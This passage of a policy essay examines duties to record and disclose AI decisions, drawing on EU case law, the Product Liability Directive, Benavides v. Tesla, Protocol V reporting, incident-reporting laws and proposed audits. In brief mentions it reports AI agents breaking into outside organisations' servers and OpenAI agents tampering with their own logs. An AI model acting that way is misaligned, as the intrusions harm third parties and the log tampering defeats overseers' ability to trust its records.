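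The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on EU law, and the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It held that the agency owed CK a concise and intelligible explanation of how it had actually used her data. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet that duty, because she could not be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it.

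Under the second part, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a state cannot fix the outcome of the weighing in advance.

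This fills the gap that Protocol V leaves. The credit agency can still argue that its formula is secret, but the agency no longer decides the question. It also doesn't have to give CK the formula, so it loses little if its claim is true. In the hiring case, the software company could let the authority inspect the formula while the applicant received a summary of the decision.

The ruling interprets a right that applies only when a machine effectively makes the decision alone, so an employer could avoid it if recruiters really did assess each application themselves. The process was also too slow for a job applicant who needs an explanation. Five years and four months passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the answer from Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

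Authorities may also struggle with the workload. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, predicts questions about when and how firms should consult them. If 8,200 applicants a year asked one employer for a review, as in the earlier example, and the employer claimed a trade secret each time, those claims alone could overwhelm an authority. It would be more practical to examine each version of the system once, record which parts are secret, and reuse that finding. The authority would still have to weigh each person's interests, but most of the technical work would already be done.

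### The Product Liability Directive

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) goes further, because a firm that withholds evidence can lose part of its case. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless.

Suppose a health chatbot tells a man to take ten times the right dose of a medicine and he ends up in hospital. He has a screenshot of the answer but doesn't know how the system produced it. Under Article 9, he must present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, and the screenshot and his medical records should do that. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the conversation log and the record of the software version.

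The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider confidential information, trade secrets and the interests of third parties, and it can take measures to keep a secret within the case. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, rather than as large amounts of raw code. The company has a similar right to evidence from the claimant, who might have to produce the rest of his conversation.

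A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court penalizes it by presuming the defect. The claimant must still prove the damage. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, such as an overdose from a wrong dose, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

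The company can rebut either presumption, for example by producing a log which shows that the man edited the screenshot, so an innocent company has a reason to disclose. A company with a damaging log might still prefer to accept the presumption, since the log could reveal the same defect to thousands of other customers. For such cases, regulators still need the power to demand the log.

The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging the law requires, so a provider cannot improve its position in court by building a system that records nothing. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

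Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it probably doesn't cover a log that the company lawfully deleted after the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period. But a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can generally do so up to ten years after the product went on sale.

### What the directive leaves out

Neither the supplier nor the rejected applicants could use these rules. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, as is data used for professional purposes. The supplier is a company with a business server, and the applicants have lost a chance of a job. Both would have to rely on other laws, which may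 give them weaker rights to evidence.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped with some of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In claims based on fault, the directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. In Jahangir's (2026) podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal. The interview followed the summer's incidents with AI agents, which had revived the argument over who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing.

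### When the directive starts, and where

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction changed this to after 8 December, according to a law firm's update, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 directive still covers products sold earlier. A car sold on 8 December 2026 that crashes in 2030 would therefore come under the old law, which has no equivalent of Article 9, unless someone had substantially modified the car in the meantime.

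Member states must write the directive into their own law by the same date. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress.

| Stage, with under four months to go | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
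| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some have acted since. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will miss that date. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the consultation on Austria's draft closed on 12 November and that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

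The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured Austrian may have to wait for the new statute to get the full benefit of Articles 9 and 10.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that some states are adopting new disclosure rules, while others rely at least partly on their existing procedures. Belgium's government has acknowledged that its present rules on producing documents fall short of what the directive requires. Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult.

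### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows what can happen when the holder of the record says it has nothing to disclose. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

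Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, traced what happened to the car's record of the crash. The car automatically sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Once Tesla's system confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database as well. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

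The plaintiffs spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot. In 2024 they got the computers back from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that this could start an update and destroy the evidence. The two sides agreed that he could work on the unit himself. That October he opened a copy of its contents and within minutes found the data, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

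Both sides then relied on the same record, which shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs argued that the system had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* gives the car's speed as about 62 miles an hour, or 91 feet a second. At that speed, the car detected the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds before impact, which left very little time for a warning to work, although an attentive driver could have seen the end of the road much sooner.

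They also disagreed about why the data had been missing. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the absence was deliberate. Smith told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case, and said in an interview that the company had been "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

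In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides the award into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. That effect is impossible to separate from the jury's view of Autopilot itself.

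Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed on 9 July. They asked the appeal court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

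The European presumption might have shortened the dispute over the data. Article 10 refers to a defendant that "fails to disclose" evidence, and doesn't require the claimant to prove that the failure was deliberate. A company that couldn't find data on its own servers would risk triggering the presumption, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

The families also had the advantage that the police had kept a physical computer with a second copy of the record. People affected by a chatbot or hiring system that runs only on the provider's servers have no such computer to examine. Even with cars, recovering the data this way may be getting harder. The hacker said that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

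### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. To see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, they sought a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from records that everyone agreed OpenAI had.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations, and that handing over the rest would invade the privacy of people who were not involved. It offered to search the sample and produce only the matching conversations. The news organisations replied that they needed the whole sample, because conversations without copied articles were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

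Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access to the conversations adequately protected users' privacy. He did not accept that she had to choose the least intrusive option.

These measures are redaction and a trusted circle on a very large scale. They protect users less well here than in a hiring log, because people tell ChatGPT long personal stories, and a story can identify someone without naming them. OpenAI's offer would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have let the defendant decide what was relevant. A neutral expert could have searched the sample for both sides, though this would have taken time and money.

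Most people harmed by a chatbot cannot afford years of argument over evidence, as the news organisations could. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that the company had refused to provide them in full. Adams was plainly an affected party, since the complaint blames the chatbot for feeding her son's delusions about her. Her estate needs her son's own chats, so a random sample with the names removed would not help it.

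### A procedure for a firm that receives a request

A firm can settle most requests without a court if it takes the steps in a sensible order.

1. **Stop deletion the same day.** Copy the relevant entries before anyone restarts, updates or tests the system. The firm can argue about disclosure later, but it cannot recover an overwritten log.
2. **Find out who is asking and what they can do with the answer.** Ask only for the proof of identity that the request requires.
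3. **Send urgent safety information within a day.** This might be a first notice about an agent's intrusion, or a warning to stop following a chatbot's advice. No dispute over the rest of the log should hold it up.
4. **Go through the remaining entries one kind at a time.** If the requester needs an entry to remove a danger, correct a decision or bring a claim, and there is no good reason for secrecy, send it.
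5. **If there is a good reason, use the mildest measure that deals with it.** Replace names with consistent codes, summarise the decision, or limit the details to a few people who can act on them. Refuse outright only if none of these would work.
6. **List what is missing.** Tell the requester what kind of information the firm has withheld, for what reason and until when, and who can review the refusal. A security reason should lapse once a repair is in place.
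7. **If the requester objects, give the complete record to the authority or court.** Include the redacted version, so that it can compare the two.

In the agent case, the AI firm would replace the employee's name in the log with a code, withhold its hidden instructions to the agent, and tell the supplier that it had done so. If the supplier suspected that those instructions included an order to break in, a court could read them and decide.

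## Checking that the duty is carried out

A firm could put that procedure in its staff manual and never follow it, and outsiders might not notice until the firm failed to answer a request. Armies are even harder to check, because nobody needs their records until there has been a war. Protocol V relies on each state to report on itself, and most of the evidence on compliance with Article 4 comes from these reports.

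### What the national reports show

A state must submit its first report 180 days after the Protocol takes effect for it, and an update by 31 March every year, according to UNODA's *Protocol V National Annual Reports and Database*. The report must cover, among other things, the steps the state has taken to carry out Article 4, on records, and Article 11, on instructions and training. It doesn't have to include strike data. The state describes its recording system in the report but keeps the records themselves for whoever will clear the land, so even a full report shows only that the state claims to have a system.

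The assessment that preceded the 2012 expert meeting found that few states reported fully even on that. Hine-Wai Loose, who worked in the Convention's support unit, told the ICRC's meeting that, besides the states that confused Article 4 with the duty to clear their own land, some sent reports too general to show whether they had detailed procedures, and others covered only the recording of explosives used in training. The reports may make practice look worse than it was. Several experts said that most armies already had some kind of recording system and that many states were at least partly complying, but nobody could confirm this from the reports.

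Reporting remains patchy. UNODA received 59 reports covering 2024 from the Protocol's 99 parties, which is about the average rate since the Protocol began. Seventeen parties have reported every year, another 41 at least half the time, and 17 less often, while 24 have never reported.

UNODA's *Final document* (2025), which records that year's conference of the parties, lists Russia and Ukraine among the states that submitted reports. Both were at war throughout 2024 and had a duty to record what they fired. Their inclusion does not show how well their gunners kept records. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose forces have fought in Yemen, are also parties but are not on the list.

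Some of the confusion over what Article 4 covers also remains. When experts from the parties discussed it in September 2025, the invited speaker talked about managing ammunition stocks. According to UNODA, delegations then described registering the ammunition they used, publishing reports on demining, and marking ammunition to prevent diversion. Of these, only registering the ammunition used clearly produces the kind of record that Article 4 requires.

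The conference that should have considered this discussion met on 10 November 2025 and could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure. Its final document notes that the experts' report "has no official status". A draft of that document, UNODA (2025), had listed Article 4 and national reporting among the report's subjects, but the adopted text mentions only clearance, technical assistance and help for victims. The parties did put Article 4 and national reporting on the experts' programme for 2026.

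The parent Convention has had similar trouble. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and Løvold reports that Russia threw the November 2026 Review Conference into disarray by blocking the agenda. A state can help to prevent scrutiny of its own conduct when decisions need consensus.

### Why compliance is weak

An expert who was present when states drafted the Protocol told the ICRC's meeting that nobody had the specific job of reviewing the national reports, or the money to do it. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do provide for such reviews. Without a reviewer, mistakes spread from one report to another. An expert from a country that had recently joined said new parties tend to use other states' reports as templates and find very little in them about Article 4.

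A reviewer would also have had little to measure a state against, because the Technical Annex is voluntary. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010), Russia's delegate told that year's conference that his country was complying fully with the Protocol and paying particular attention to how it archived and transferred information on explosives used. He also welcomed confirmation that the annex was only a recommendation. The European Union's representative called for "strict and effective" implementation of Article 4. Neither could have shown that a particular record had too little detail, because there is no binding list of what a record must contain.

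An army that wants to keep records seems to have fewer problems with the annex. The rapporteur on recording at the ICRC's meeting found the annex's requirements quite well defined and said states were mostly comfortable with them.

The dispute over whether a recording system must exist in peacetime affects when compliance can be checked. If the minority were right that it need not, inspectors would have nothing to inspect until a war had begun, when they would be least welcome. One government expert said that intensive training in recording could make a small country look as if it were preparing to fight. Other experts knew of no state that had run into this problem.

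Armies were also reluctant. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot said French army headquarters had at first reacted rather negatively, and Lieutenant Colonel Peter Sonnex said the British military also saw the Protocol as a constraint. In most states the foreign ministry compiles the national report from information that the armed forces and other departments supply, so a reluctant army can leave the ministry with little to report.

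### How armies came round

Article 11 deals with reluctance by requiring orders and training. Britain was not yet a party in 2012, but it had a recording policy with the status of a Defence Council order. The policy was added to military doctrine and then to courses for the people who select targets. The United States gave specific instruction only to engineers and bomb disposal staff, and general training in the laws of war to everyone else. Ireland trained all users of explosives and included recording in every exercise, even when the explosions were simulated. In Colonel Jim Burke's experience, adopting a policy was not enough, and changing an army's habits took constant advocacy over a long period.

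Orders worked better alongside an appeal to the army's own interests. Madiot's side argued to French headquarters that records show how accurate weapons are, keep soldiers safer and make it easier to hand over territory after a war. Burke pointed out that when a shell hits the wrong target or the army's own troops, investigators need to know what the unit fired, when and where. According to Madiot, French forces came to see Article 4 as a way to improve their operations, and recorded and handed over information during the Libya campaign. He was describing his own side's success, but the practical reasons for keeping records don't depend on his account.

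It should persuade AI firms even more easily. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 87 per cent of respondents said their organisations automatically recorded information about their algorithmic systems. When asked why they kept records, 74 per cent said it was to monitor or improve performance, and 65 per cent said it was to check that the system worked or to find faults.

However, those with reasons to keep a record may still not want to share it, as Israel's delay in handing over its strike data showed. We should therefore expect firms to record a good deal without being forced, and focus the checking on whether the information reaches the people affected.

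### Which weaknesses would carry over

The peacetime dispute would mostly not arise with an AI duty, because firms use their systems every day and an inspector could always ask for recent records.

Inspectors of AI logs would face the same problem that Protocol V's voluntary annex creates. The AI Act leaves most of the contents of a hiring system's log to the provider, and firms can choose whether to follow the technical standards. An inspector who finds that a log omits the software version may be unable to show that the law required the provider to record it.

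AI deployments only partly share Protocol V's lack of a reviewer, because AI regulators have powers that nobody has under the Protocol. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, national authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other tests are not enough. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a firm to preserve documents and appoint independent auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a firm refuses to cooperate. But it has exclusive responsibility mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally oversee a recruitment product built on somebody else's model, and many member states have been slow to set up their authorities.

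Firms could also repeat the mistake of the states that reported on their own territory. If asked "Did you have any AI incidents?", a firm may think only of its own servers. It would be better to ask the firm how many outside organisations' systems its agents changed without permission that year, and how many of those organisations it told.

### Reports to authorities

AI laws already require some firms to report serious incidents. The two most relevant duties are in Article 73 of the AI Act and in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

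| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most computationally demanding models |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
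| Duty to tell victims | None | None |

Article 73, like the right to an explanation, depends in practice on the delayed high-risk rules, so providers of hiring systems will probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for authorities. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider must report to the authority within 15 days of either of them becoming aware of the incident, though it can send an incomplete report first. The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report. Up to 22 days can therefore pass before the authority acts, and even then the applicants may not be told anything.

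Many faults would never enter this process. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A software update that marked down older applicants could well count as a breach of those laws. The March version that misread dates written in words probably wouldn't, unless most of the people who write dates that way belonged to a protected group. Faults in the haulage company's agent wouldn't enter the process either, because the agent isn't a high-risk system.

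SB 53 has a higher threshold for reporting. Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to meet none of these conditions. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents' tampering with their logs might fall into this category. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the tampering, but not necessarily the break-in.

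Hugging Face could not have obtained such a report by asking for it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised. Both laws could fill the gap with little extra work by requiring the firm to warn the affected organisation or person no later than it reports to the authority.

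### Penalties

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation against large developers, in cases brought by the state's attorney general. Article 99 of the AI Act allows larger fines, up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only for breaches of listed duties. The list includes the duties of providers and deployers to keep logs and the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, but not the provider's duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents to the authorities.

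An employer that hides a serious incident from the software company therefore risks the listed fine, while a software company that hides it from the authority faces whatever penalty its member state has set. The 2026 amendments removed this inconsistency only for systems under the AI Office, which can impose the listed fine for any breach of the Act.

For small firms the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A software company with a turnover of 20 million euros could be fined at most 600,000 euros for failing to keep its logs. If it thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost is 60,000 euros. A good log might help 60 rejected applicants claim 2,000 euros each, or 120,000 euros in all, so a company that considered only money would do better not to keep one. Raising the chance of detection to one in two would raise the expected cost to 300,000 euros without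 any increase in the fine, which is a strong argument for routine checks.

### Investigators and resident evaluators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents without relying on any AI statute. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

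With a subpoena, the FTC can get emails and internal assessments that no firm would put in an incident report. But it opened this investigation only in the summer of 2026, and it can't get a log that nobody made. The agency is also looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may ask for little of the information an affected company needs to clean its servers.

Outside evaluators can look earlier. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though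 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

One case already suggests that this kind of scrutiny helps. Anthropic's own search missed the fourth of its 2026 intrusions, and the company found it while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, since bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank did not invite them. The evaluators' right to publish also does little for a victim who needs to act quickly. If an evaluator found an intrusion that the firm had not disclosed, the supplier would need a private warning that day, not a redacted report some weeks later. The agreements would be more useful to affected parties if they let evaluators contact an authority directly whenever a firm failed to send a required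 notice.

### Records that suit the record-keeper

Inspectors and evaluators mostly see what the firm has chosen to record. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 88 per cent of respondents said people inside the organisation helped define what it recorded, while 16 per cent said outsiders were primarily responsible.

Twenty-three of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, while 58 per cent said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the changes were positive. One respondent reported that people made "mass changes" to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. An auditor who announces a visit and reads only the current file can miss this kind of tampering. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years'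 experience, so the survey can't show how common such behaviour is.

People can also satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which staff who are required to come to the office swipe in and soon leave. Amazon responded by setting a minimum stay of two hours. In the hiring case, a log might show that a recruiter reviewed each rejection even if they only opened the application for two seconds and clicked "confirm". Recording how long each application stayed open would expose this until recruiters learned to leave applications open without reading them.

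Altered entries are easier to detect than missing ones. Each night the firm could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of that day's log and send it to the regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the applicants, but if anyone later changes even one score, the log will no longer match it. The firm would therefore have to add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. A fingerprint can't expose an event that the firm never logged, so an auditor also needs evidence from outside the log.

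### Fifty decisions and a stopwatch

An auditor can test a firm's record-keeping before its AI system has harmed anyone. The simplest test is to pick 50 of the system's past decisions and time how long the firm takes to produce a usable record of each, with working contact details for the person or organisation affected.

The auditor should pick the 50 from records other than the log, because a sample drawn from the log could never reveal a missing entry. In the hiring case, the auditor could draw them from the rejection emails on the employer's mail server. For agents, the auditor could use the firm's network records to find 50 tasks in which an agent sent commands to outside machines. If the only trace is an internet address, a hosting company that agrees to forward a message would count as a contact.

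A record is usable if it contains the minimum contents suggested earlier and someone outside the firm can understand it. At ten minutes each, 50 records take one person just over eight hours, so two working days is a generous limit for hiring. For agents, the limit should be 24 hours, to match the deadline for warning a victim.

The firm should fail if it exceeds the limit, or if three or more of the 50 lack a usable record or a contact. The chance of failing depends on how many of all its decisions have this problem:

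| Share of all decisions without a usable record or contact | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | More than 99% |

A careful firm rarely fails the test and a very careless one nearly always does, but the test is weak for firms in between. An employer that lacks proper records for 5 per cent of its 200,000 applications a year, or 10,000 people, would pass more often than not. For large systems, the auditor should check 300 decisions and fail the firm if nine or more lack a proper record. That employer would then fail over 95 per cent of the time.

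### Planted cases

Retrieving old records doesn't show that a firm would notice a new problem, so the auditor should also plant fake problems in the logs. For an AI agent, the auditor could set up a decoy server and work with one senior person at the firm to add a realistic record to the day's logs, showing an agent breaking into the server. The staff who search the logs would not know about the test. Under the deadlines proposed earlier, they would have seven days to find the entry and one more day to send the notice. The firm fails if no warning has reached the decoy's security address by the end of the eighth day, or if the warning leaves out what the agent installed and where.

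In the hiring case, the auditor could submit 20 invented applications over several months, all with employment dates written in words. The auditor would then ask the employer to suppose that the software had misread such dates, and to list everyone affected within the 30 days suggested for a real fault. The employer would fail if the list omitted two or more of the 20, because it would probably omit real applicants at a similar rate. The auditor would have to withdraw any invented applicant who reached the interview stage.

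Someone should also test whether recipients can use the notices and records. Ten security engineers from small companies could each get a sample notice and an hour to find the program on a test server. Ten people without technical training could read a hiring record and explain how the software had interpreted the applicant's experience. If three or more people in either group fail, the firm has produced a record that its recipients can't use, even if it is complete.

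Armies could run much the same tests without revealing anything about a war. Ireland records explosives in peacetime too, so a reviewer could choose 50 firings from last year's exercises and ask for the location, number, type and fuse of each. A state that says it needs no system until war begins could not take the test, and should have to disclose that in its national report.

A firm that fails the audit should get 60 days to fix its system before the auditor checks a new sample. A second failure should count as a breach of the duty, so that the regulator can fine the firm even if no one has been harmed.
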